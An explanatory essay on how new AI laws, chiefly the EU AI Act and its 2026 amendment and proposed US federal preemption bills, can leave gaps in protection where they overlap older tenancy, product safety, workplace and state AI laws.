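# Protective gaps where new AI regulation overlaps existing law

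## What a protective gap is and how two laws come to overlap

AI regulation is law written specifically for artificial intelligence systems and the companies that build or use them. The broadest example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and several US states have passed narrower laws. These laws all apply to activities that older laws already covered. A bank that scores loan applicants with software already had duties under data protection, consumer credit and anti-discrimination law, and a maker of surgical robots already had to follow product safety law. Bogucki, Engler and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act and emerging EU digital acquis*, compared the European Commission's draft of the AI Act with 14 other EU laws and identified eight likely problem areas, including mismatched terminology, data protection and weak enforcement. A later study for the European Parliament covered similar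 issues.

A new law usually adds protection, paperwork or both, but sometimes it leaves people with less protection than they had. A protective gap is a harm left without an effective duty, enforcer or remedy because of how two laws interact. Any one of the three can be missing. The term excludes the many AI harms that no law has ever covered, which are ordinary unregulated risks. A duty counts as effective only if an authority enforces it or victims can sue over a breach.

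### Testing for a gap

The test takes one harm and compares the legal position under the new law with the position on the same day if the new law had never passed. The comparison covers who has a duty to prevent the harm, which authority enforces that duty, what the victim can obtain, and the date from which each of these applies.

Suppose a region's tenancy law covers landlords who use scoring software to choose tenants. A landlord who rejects someone because of a score must give reasons and have a person look at the application again. The regional housing office can fine landlords who don't, and the applicant can sue for three months' rent. The national parliament then passes an AI act that requires makers of scoring software to test it for errors, has a national technology agency supervise the testing, and bars regions from regulating automated scoring. The bar takes effect at once, but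 the testing duty starts two years later to give makers time to prepare.

Marta applies for a flat, and the software confuses her with a namesake who has unpaid debts. Without the act, the landlord would owe Marta reasons and a second look, the housing office could enforce that duty, and she could sue. In the first two years of the act, nobody owes her anything. After that, the software's maker has a duty to test it, which an agency enforces. The testing may well catch more errors than the housing office did, and whether tenants as a group end up better off depends on how good it is. But however good it is, Marta has lost her claim for money, so a gap in the remedy remains.

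If the act had left the tenancy law in place, the landlord and the software maker would both have duties and Marta would keep her claim. This is duplication, which costs money but doesn't open a gap. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the first substantive amendment to the AI Act, created a real case on 2 December 2026, when its prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent took effect. Other laws already covered much of this conduct, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The amendment's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) leave criminal prosecution and victims' national remedies in place, and limit only double punishment for the same act. Duplication still burdens companies. In a 1981 audit, GAO, the auditing office of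 the US Congress, listed 18 examples of two or more agencies enforcing rules on the same matter, and companies in many of them complained of delay and of one agency reopening another's decision.

Two laws can also conflict outright. If the tenancy law required landlords to keep every score for two years and the AI act required them to delete it after thirty days, no landlord could obey both. A conflict can lead to a gap because someone has to resolve it, and doing so removes one of the two rules.

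Two limits can differ in strictness without conflicting. For the solvent methylene chloride, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows workers an average exposure of 2 parts per million, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allows 25. An employer who meets the lower limit meets both. Bloomberg Government's *Debate Swirls Over Agency Oversight of Workplace Chemical Safety* describes a draft bill that would have stopped the EPA from issuing chemical rules inconsistent with another agency's. Randy Rabinowitz of the OSH Law Project saw no inconsistency in a tighter limit. Another person in the article expected the EPA to have to defer to OSHA's limits, many of which OSHA itself describes on its website as outdated.

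So a good deal of protection depended on one adjective, and some workers had more at stake than others. The EPA points out that its chemicals statute, the Toxic Substances Control Act, also covers volunteers, the self-employed and some state and local government workers whom OSHA's statute leaves out. If the EPA withdrew its limit, employees would still have OSHA's weaker one, but a self-employed furniture stripper would have none.

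### The rules for deciding which law gives way

In the United States, preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt expressly, with a clause that lists what states may not regulate. Courts can also infer field preemption where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state law, and conflict preemption where nobody can comply with both laws or where the state law would obstruct what Congress set out to do. The doctrine does not require the federal law to protect people as well as the state law it displaces.

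How much a state loses depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling forbids them to go further than the federal rule. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* gives the Clean Air Act as an example of a floor. California and Connecticut have adopted air quality standards stricter than the EPA's, while the federal standards override weaker ones elsewhere. Ceilings were far less common than floors when the US law professor William Buzbee (2009) described the two.

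The EU equivalent is harmonisation. Under minimum harmonisation, member states must meet the EU standard and may add to it. Full harmonisation bars them from keeping or adding stricter rules on the matters the EU law covers. One statute can do both. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that the AI Act fully harmonises the duties of providers, the bodies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name. On Gill-Pedro's reading, the fundamental rights assessment that public bodies must carry out before using certain systems is only a minimum, so a member state could demand a more rigorous one. The Act's first recital leans towards full harmonisation, because it bars member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. Article 2(11) makes an exception for employment by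 letting member states keep or pass rules more favourable to workers, in the amended text set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

When two laws of the same rank conflict and neither has a provision on which prevails, lawyers turn to the maxim *lex specialis*, under which the specific rule prevails over the general one. The maxim is less helpful with AI because either law could count as the specific one. An AI law is specific about the technology but general about the sector, and medical device law is the reverse. Legislators therefore often write the order of priority into the text. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, for example, has a gap-filling clause, which applies the regulation only to risks that more specific safety law does not cover.

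A less careful clause can have the opposite effect. Section 4(b)(1) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, quoted in Mondaq's *OSH Law Primer Part XVII*, exempts working conditions over which another federal agency exercises its own authority to set or enforce safety standards, regardless of how good those standards are. Congress saw the danger for chemicals and provided in the Toxic Substances Control Act that EPA action under that act does not count as such an exercise, which is why both solvent limits can apply at once. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act contains a more demanding condition, an equivalence test. Certain duties for AI in regulated products may yield to product law only where that law protects at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall.

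Legislators who want to keep an older protection usually write a saving clause, which leaves named laws or remedies in place. The AI Act has several. Article 2(9) preserves EU consumer protection and product safety rules, and under one recital, existing rights and remedies, including compensation for defective products, "remain unaffected and fully applicable".

Exceptions limit how much such a clause protects. In the original wording, available in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), the clause protecting data protection law made an exception for a permission that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect bias. The amended clause protects data protection law in much the same words, but its exception is wider. It now refers to a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers (the bodies that use AI systems professionally) and to providers of other systems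 and models.

Courts can also read a saving clause narrowly. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord that had no driver's airbag and sued Honda for negligent design. The federal car safety statute had a saving clause, under which complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked the claim anyway, by five votes to four. The federal standard had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraint systems, and the majority held that a state-law duty to fit airbags would have removed that choice.

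### Why more law can mean less protection

Two laws can both cover a harm on paper and still leave it unaddressed. Buzbee offered an explanation in a 2003 article on what he called the "regulatory commons". On a common pasture, each herder gains from adding animals but shares the damage with everyone else, so the pasture is overgrazed. Buzbee saw a similar problem among regulators when many bodies could act and none has the main responsibility. A body that acts spends its own money and political capital, while all of them share the blame for doing nothing, so each has reason to wait. Urban sprawl was one of his examples.

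Marta could get no help even if the AI act had left the tenancy law untouched. The housing office might assume that the technology agency now handles cases involving software, while the agency might leave cases involving tenants to the housing office.

The other way a new law can reduce protection is by displacing existing law. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that a regulatory ceiling puts the whole decision in one institution at one time. If that institution acts on outdated information, the industry captures it, or it never returns to the subject, no one else is allowed to correct the mistake. With a floor, states can still add rules and courts can still hear claims, and both bring out information that the federal agency lacked. The usual reply is that a single rule gives manufacturers certainty. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books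 on Preemption Part Two* accepts that reply in a few settings, such as when physical requirements clash or differences between states destroy economies of scale, but regards those settings as rare. Some software rules might qualify, but a duty to report accidents to a second authority probably would not.

Buzbee blames inaction on having many regulators in one argument and values having many regulators in another. The two arguments are compatible if what matters is whether one regulator has a clear duty to act first. A floor gives one body that duty and leaves the others free to add further protections.

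Todd Aagaard makes a stronger case for overlap in *Regulatory Overlap, Overlapping Legal Fields, and Statutory Discontinuities* (2011). He studied six cases in which the EPA and OSHA managed shared jurisdiction well. He concluded that overlap, which lawmakers and scholars commonly treat as waste, lets agencies smooth over the problems caused by "discontinuities", the places where one statute stops and the next does not quite begin. Because all six cases are successes, they show that agencies can do this but not how often they do. Camacho and Glicksman similarly conclude in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (2019) that more overlap among bank regulators might have stopped institutions from choosing the weakest one.

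If Aagaard is right, a reform that removes an overlap between laws deserves at least as much suspicion as one that creates an overlap, because removing the overlap may eliminate the only rule that covered a gap.

### The AI laws and their dates

The AI Act sorts AI mainly by use. It prohibits a short list of practices. High-risk systems have the most extensive duties, including risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product safety laws. AI that is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment. Some of these products, now including machinery, fall almost entirely under their own sector's law instead. The Act also requires transparency, such as telling people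 they are dealing with a machine and labelling deepfakes. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules, and the largest have additional ones. Most everyday software that uses AI has very few duties under the Act.

The 2026 amendment moved the dates for the high-risk rules. The European Union said it did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities.

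| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions; machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
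| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |

A delay of this sort becomes a protective gap if duties that do not yet apply have already displaced some older or national protection, as in Marta's first two years. Delay alone leaves existing claims in place, so a job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in 2027 has the same data protection and discrimination claims as in 2023.

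Systems already on the market matter more than the table suggests. The high-risk duties apply to a system first marketed before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers a type and model, so marketing a single unit before that date is enough to qualify. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell the tool to private employers in 2032 without meeting the high-risk duties, if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the exemption has no end date for the private sector. The amendment also extended the exemption to sixteen more months of new products by moving the start of the Annex III duties. The prohibitions apply to old systems whether or not their design changes.

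In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Because all three are state laws, a federal statute could preempt any of them.

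## When an AI law bars states or member countries from doing more

No federal statute yet stops US states from regulating AI in general. Republicans in Congress and the White House have sought one since May 2025, and some Democrats joined them in 2026. The attempts differ considerably in how much state authority they would remove.

| Attempt | What it would take from states | Position in December 2026 |
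|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, May 2025 | Enforcement of most AI-specific laws for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
| Language for the defence bill, late 2025 | Enforcement of AI laws | Republicans dropped it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly | Displaces no state law by itself |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Power to regulate AI development, and other laws that impose "undue burdens" | A recommendation to Congress |
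| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | A discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | A House bill that has not become law |

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the moratorium would have removed every state AI law that was not generally applicable and put essentially nothing in its place. The moratorium's text used the word "regulating", which can cover more than statutes. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, criticising a similar provision, argues that the Supreme Court counts common-law and product liability claims as regulation. On that reading, someone injured by an automated system would have no recourse against its developer.

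By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but gave up. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Senate majority leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and described both sides as "kind of dug in".

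President Trump then signed an executive order. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one used federal agencies to pressure states. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome AI laws. It also called for a proposal to Congress, which became the framework of March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would let states keep general laws, including those against fraud and those protecting children and consumers, and decide how their own agencies use AI. States could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

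### The clause in the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, based their draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), on the same division between development and use. Section 121 would forbid states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

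Development means what a developer does with a model before deploying it. This includes setting training objectives, training the model, fine-tuning it (adjusting an already trained model with more data) and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. A developer is anyone who sets those objectives and carries out or directs the work, so a bank that fine-tunes someone else's model could be a developer. Deploying a model means making it "available for use, copying, or combination with other software".

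The main reason to expect gaps is that the clause covers any AI model, while the draft's main federal duties apply only to frontier developers. The heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company that trains a model to screen tenants would escape state rules on how to train it, and the draft would not replace them with federal ones.

It is also unclear whether states could regulate a company's internal use of a model it never releases. They could if giving employees access counts as making the model available for use. If only a release to outsiders counts, everything the company does with the model remains part of the development phase, however long it continues.

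Two exemptions limit the bar. The first preserves laws of general applicability and any remedy under a state's common law. A ban on hiring discrimination and a negligence claim would therefore both survive, which answers the main complaint about the verb in the moratorium. A right to sue created by a state's AI-specific statute might not survive, because it is neither a generally applicable law nor a common-law remedy. The second exemption preserves laws on activities at or after deployment, including the distribution and use of products built on a model. A separate provision keeps the powers the draft gives state officials, mainly to enforce its rules for frontier developers.

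How much state law the draft would displace depends on the words "specifically regulating". No existing preemption statute uses them, according to Bullock, who compares them with two phrases that courts already know. "Relating to" is broader and displaces any state law with a "connection with" the federal subject or a "reference to" it. A version of that phrase in the federal pensions statute has produced decades of litigation. "Expressly regulates", from the CAN-SPAM Act on junk email, is narrower and displaces a state law only if its text names and regulates the subject. Bullock places the draft's phrase between the two and expects judges to apply a functional test, under which a state law is displaced if it in effect regulates AI development.

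### Why a court may look at effect

The case that best supports this prediction is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). In 2008 an undercover video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse abusing cows that could not stand. California responded by requiring slaughterhouses to kill such animals at once, and it banned the sale of their meat. Federal rules were different for pigs. A pig that could not walk might only be tired, so an inspector could hold it for observation and later pass it for slaughter. The Federal Meat Inspection Act barred states from imposing requirements on slaughterhouse operations that added to the federal ones or differed from them. (Bullock describes the California law as one about inhumanely raised pigs, but the dispute was over pigs that could not walk.)

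California argued that its sales ban, at least, regulated commerce, not slaughterhouse operations. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, writing that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". The Court reasoned that if the ban stood, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by wording it as a ban on selling the meat.

A state could easily try the same workaround with AI. If it could not tell developers how to train a model, it might ban the sale of models that weren't trained the way it wanted. *National Meat* gives a court good reason to strike down such a ban. Bullock goes further, expecting the draft to displace any law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models.

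That may be too pessimistic. The meat statute had no exemption for laws on sale, whereas the draft preserves laws on "distribution, offering, or use". Judges usually avoid reading a provision in a way that leaves it with little effect, and this exemption would preserve little if they struck down every rule on finished products that developers have to prepare for during training. The word "specifically" also suggests that the draft is meant to block laws aimed at development. But the Honda case showed that a saving clause can fail even when its wording seems clear. A reasonable guess is that judges would strike down a ban on selling models trained in the wrong way but uphold a rule on how a chatbot behaves if companies had several ways to meet it.

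### Four state laws under the clause

California's SB 53 is the easy case because a similar federal rule and an enforcer would remain if the bipartisan federal draft preempted it. SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and makes frontier developers report serious safety incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* quotes a document from Trahan's office that calls this law and its New York and Illinois counterparts "federalized". The draft contains similar duties, which state attorneys general could opt in to enforce, although a state's lawsuit would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

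SB 53 also protects employees who report a substantial danger to the public, even if nobody has broken the law. Bullock points out that the draft's whistleblower section protects only those who report a violation of federal law. A rule against retaliation may not be one that "regulates development," but if a court held that it was, an engineer fired for reporting a dangerous but lawful training run would have no claim under SB 53.

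TRAIGA, the Texas AI act, bans the development of systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct, or that are meant to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Bullock lists it among the laws that the draft would almost certainly preempt. TRAIGA also bans distributing such systems, and Texas could still enforce that ban because the draft exempts laws on deployment. Ordinary criminal law on abuse material would also stay in force. Texas would lose the power to enforce TRAIGA's bans on these systems only against a developer who had not yet released the system or who kept it for private use.

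Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's law on algorithmic bias with lighter requirements, is on the same list. A court would probably have to decide separately whether each duty in a law of this type concerns use or development. A requirement that employers tell rejected applicants that software played a part in the decision concerns use and would survive, while a requirement that the software's maker record its training data concerns development and would be barred. A duty to give customers a technical document at the point of sale could fit either category, since the sale is part of deployment but much of the document would describe training. Applicants would still get the employer's notice, but it would be less useful if the employer could no longer find out from the maker how the software worked.

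The hardest case is a child-safety law for chatbots, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. It regulates whoever operates the chatbot, which looks like deployment. Bullock is unsure that it would survive, because an operator might be able to comply only through changes to the model's training. In *US Federal*, the law firm DLA Piper expects the draft to leave laws on companion chatbots unaffected. DLA Piper seems right wherever filters, age checks or instructions to the model are enough, and a company that rents someone else's model often has no other means of complying. But the validity of a child protection law would then depend on engineering evidence, which may differ between products. A company could also benefit considerably, even if it eventually lost, if a judge suspended the law during the case.

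The clearest gap concerns another Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan accepts that the draft would preempt this law. According to its *Section-by-Section Summary*, a federal agency would instead run a pilot programme to create a template for documenting models and their data. Developers would apparently not have to use the template. A Californian photographer who suspected that a small image company had trained on her pictures could no longer count on having a published summary to check, and no federal rule would require the company to publish one.

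### Whether one federal rule is worth the loss

The usual argument for a ceiling is the cost of obeying fifty different laws. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the draft's proponents say consistent national standards support innovation and reduce fragmentation. This argument has some force for AI models, because a company can hardly train a separate model for each state. It would train to the strictest state's rules, so that state's legislature would be deciding for all the others.

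For frontier developers, though, the predicted patchwork of state laws has mostly not appeared so far. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that those that passed largely match what companies already do. State laws on chatbots and automated decisions vary more, and the draft would leave much of that variation in place.

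Bullock's better argument for federal law is that states lack the capacity to regulate frontier developers well. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers, but the developer picks and pays the auditor, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by causing them as little trouble as possible. The draft would have a federal agency license auditors and set minimum requirements for their work. Bullock sees a similar weakness in SB 53, which lets a company comply by publishing a framework with very little in it, and gives xAI's as an example.

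This is a good reason to have a federal law, but it doesn't explain why that law should preempt state rules. A federal agency could license auditors while Illinois kept its own rules. The link between federal regulation and preemption is political. Bullock describes the draft as a bargain in which Obernolte accepted real duties for developers and Trahan accepted broad preemption. If no other bargain is available, rejecting preemption may mean having no federal law.

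Opponents think the draft would restrict the states too much. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Bullock worries less about existing state laws than about those that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. States have so far passed AI laws much more easily than Congress, so a federal framework that is adequate in 2026 could stay unchanged for years after it becomes inadequate. The three-year limit helps, but Congress could extend it, and three years is a long time at the current pace of AI development. Bullock concludes that the draft contains the best federal framework anyone has proposed but would do more harm than good as written. Bullock thinks a version that displaced only the state duties it replaced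 would be a very reasonable compromise.

The bill that followed comes close to this. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 to create "a uniform national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle them, and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States could still protect minors, regulate the use of AI and set rules for their own purchases. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts as the targets. The Texas, Colorado and Idaho laws would largely survive, and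 so would AB 2013, unless a court treated its summaries as disclosures about catastrophic risk.

Section 9 of the bill would restrict states in fewer areas, but it has no end date, so those restrictions would be permanent. The word "new" is also a problem, because SB 53's duties already exist and California could argue that the bar does not cover them.

The preempted area for incident reporting is also wider than the federal duty that replaces state rules. It includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting this to frontier models or catastrophic harm. The federal duty covers only critical incidents with frontier models. Suppose a small model that clinics use to calculate doses makes an error and injures several patients. A state could require the clinics to report it, but a state law requiring AI developers to report such errors might be preempted, and the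 bill would not require the developer to report it either. A court could read the subsection more narrowly because its heading refers to "Frontier AI". Congress could also narrow it by adding the word "frontier" to the text.

The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action when it was last available in September. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections but thinks the elections could still lead to a federal standard.

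### What EU countries may still add

The EU's AI Act already limits the rules that member countries can add, but the scope of that limit is uncertain. The Act's ban on national restrictions that it does not explicitly authorise appears only in the first recital, not in any article. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no obligations of their own, so the limit extends only as far as the articles harmonise national law. Within that area, national courts must refuse to apply any national rule that conflicts with the Act.

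A member state therefore could not make the provider of high-risk hiring software pass a national safety test on top of the Act's own assessment. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows exceptions, but few protections against AI would qualify. A state can ask the European Commission to let it keep an existing stricter rule for reasons such as public health. To introduce a new one, it needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and a problem specific to that state.

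The Act's exception for workers, Article 2(11), is more useful, and it covers collective agreements as well as national laws. Since 2021, for instance, Spain has required companies to tell works councils about the algorithms that affect working conditions and access to jobs. The exception does not help tenants, patients or students. It may not even help every job applicant, since someone rejected by a hiring system is not yet a worker.

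The Act also lets member states set stricter rules for biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. It prohibits police from doing this live in public places except for a few purposes, including searching for missing people and preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Article 5(5) allows even those uses only where a national law authorises them, and it lets states pass stricter laws. The full prohibition applies in a country that passes no authorising law. For searches through recorded footage, Article 26(10) generally requires police to request approval from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, and to stop if the request is rejected. States may pass stricter laws here too. The approval duty starts only in December 2027, with the other high-risk rules. A state that wanted a stricter rule before then would be relying on a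 permission that does not yet apply, though it could argue that the Act's limit on stricter national rules does not yet apply either.

Outside these exceptions, the position is much less clear. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out that the Commission's first draft defined AI so broadly that it included ordinary statistical methods. The draft set harmonised rules for marketing and using all such systems but imposed substantial duties only on high-risk ones. The paper warns that if the draft fully harmonised the whole field, member states might have to drop their own rules for the remaining systems, even though the Act put almost nothing in their place. The draft Great American AI Act has the same structure, because it bars state regulation across all models while imposing duties on only a few.

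The final text partly addresses this objection. It defines AI more narrowly, which leaves more ordinary software outside the Act and open to national regulation. It also adds permissions for stricter national rules on worker protection and biometrics. But the legislators kept the sentence in the recital, and companies can use the new permissions to argue against stricter protection for any group not covered by them. For example, a company can argue that if states needed explicit permission to protect workers better, they have no power to do the same for tenants.

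The opposite argument is that an EU law harmonises only what it regulates. On this view, states remain free to regulate the many everyday systems the Act doesn't address, subject to the general rules on free movement of goods and services. Gill-Pedro's reading falls between these positions, treating the Act as a ceiling for providers' duties and a floor for the fundamental rights assessment. This reading fits the articles better than either extreme, since the Act regulates the design of high-risk systems in great detail but their use much less closely. It is harder to reconcile with the recital, which explicitly mentions use.

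Other EU laws also protect some national rules on AI. Since 2016 French law has required public authorities to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them and to explain its main features on request. France can defend at least part of this rule against the argument that the AI Act bars it as a restriction on the use of AI. EU data protection law lets states authorise fully automated decisions if they provide suitable safeguards, and the AI Act leaves data protection law in place.

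Italy's Law 132/2025 is a more direct test. It requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI. Lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work and must tell clients about it. Many of the systems these rules cover are not high-risk, so the AI Act imposes little on them, the situation Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described. Suppose a client complains that her lawyer secretly let a chatbot draft her defence. The lawyer could reply that the Italian rule restricts the use of an AI system in a way the Act does not authorise. Italy would answer that it is regulating the legal profession, as it always has. Only the Court of Justice of the EU could settle the matter. If the lawyer won, the client could still sue for professional negligence, but only if the defence was bad.

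Italian legislators evidently saw the risk. Their law includes a clause under which it creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. The clause makes the law less open to challenge but harder to enforce in court, because a professional can cite it against the duty to tell clients about AI use. A government that is unsure how much the AI Act lets it add may also decide not to propose a protection at all, and that effect is difficult to measure.

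## Products and sectors taken out of AI law

Legislators often leave a product, sector or body out of an AI law because an older law already covers it. Whether people lose protection depends on what the older law requires. An aircraft maker with no duties under the EU's AI Act still has to satisfy aviation regulators that the aircraft is safe to fly. But when a hospital is exempt because it follows health privacy rules, those rules do not require its software to treat patients correctly.

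### The two lists in Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act lists product safety laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment, and the AI Act applies together with them. A manufacturer whose lift uses AI to detect people in the doorway must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as lift law. A single assessment under the lift law's procedure covers both. The authority that inspects lifts normally enforces the Act for them too.

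Section B includes the laws on aircraft, cars, trains and ships' equipment. Under Article 2(2), the only parts of the AI Act that apply to high-risk AI in these products are the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, an option for member states to allow tests in real conditions, and the Act's closing articles. Several of the closing articles amend the sector laws so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for the sector. Manufacturers have no new duties until the Commission writes those rules.

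Article 2(2) excludes the rest of the Act only for high-risk systems. A car's voice assistant is not high-risk, so the Act's ordinary transparency rules apply to it. The automatic braking system can kill someone if it fails, yet on a literal reading not even the Act's prohibitions apply to it.

### An industrial robot changes lists

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that also postponed the high-risk duties, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026.

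Suppose a robot arm packs car parts beside human workers. A camera system trained on images of people slows the arm when someone approaches and stops it when they come within reach, so the camera system is a safety component. EU machinery law requires a third-party assessment when machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. If the camera system fits that description, it meets both conditions for being high-risk.

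If machinery had stayed in Section A, the robot's maker and the factory would have had to meet the Act's high-risk duties from August 2028. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, which means detailed rules that it adopts under a power in an existing law. The clause, set out in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires the additions to reflect the "relevant requirements" of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act and of Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, and to give a level of protection consistent with the Act.

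| AI Act duty or sanction for the robot | Must the Commission reproduce it? | What other law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity (Chapter III, Section 2) | Yes | Machinery law covers part of this |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Yes | Little that is specific to AI |
| Keeping the system's logs (Article 19) | Yes | Machinery law requires storage of some safety data |
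| Monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Yes | Manufacturers must report machines that present a risk |
| Keeping documents, correcting faults, duties of importers and distributors (Articles 18 and 20 to 24) | No | Similar duties in machinery law |
| Cooperation from suppliers of AI components (Article 25) | No | Whatever the contract provides |
| Duties of the factory as deployer (Article 26) | No | Workplace safety law, in part |
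| Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Article 99) | No | Penalties that each member state sets |

Most of the missing duties on manufacturers matter little, because machinery law has its own versions. Article 25 of the AI Act is harder to replace. Many robot makers buy their vision software from another company, and Article 25 would have required a written agreement giving the robot maker the information and technical access it needed to comply. A small manufacturer now has to bargain for these, and a large software supplier may refuse.

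Article 26 would have required the factory to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. Some of this protection remains, because EU workplace safety law already requires employers to train workers and consult them about the safety effects of new technology. But suppose the camera fails to recognise a kneeling worker, and a colleague hits the emergency stop in time. If the factory had reason to think the system presented a risk, Article 26 would have required it to suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. Without that duty, other factories with the same robot may not hear about the fault.

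The Commission cannot easily restore the deployer duties in its delegated act. It can amend an annex about how manufacturers design and build machines, and the Machinery Regulation mainly regulates the companies that make and sell them. Even the duties on its list fit awkwardly in that annex, since incident reporting concerns what a company does after the sale.

The delegated act will also contain "health and safety requirements", while the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well. Safety and rights problems often overlap. For example, a camera that recognises dark-skinned workers less reliably is both discriminatory and dangerous. If the factory used the footage to discipline slow workers, safety rules would not protect them, but data protection law would still apply. AI that evaluates workers' performance is also on the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which the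 machinery change does not affect.

Some protections that appear to be lost never applied in the first place. The fundamental rights impact assessment, registration in the EU's database of high-risk systems and the individual right to an explanation apply only to uses listed in Annex III, so they never covered a robot that was high-risk solely as a product.

### If the replacement rules are late

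The robot's move makes almost no difference until 2 August 2028, because no Annex I product has high-risk duties before then. Existing law still protects the people around the robot. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive in January 2027, requires self-evolving control systems to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. It also requires that people be able to correct the machine at any time. The employer has its own safety duties, and an injured worker can claim compensation.

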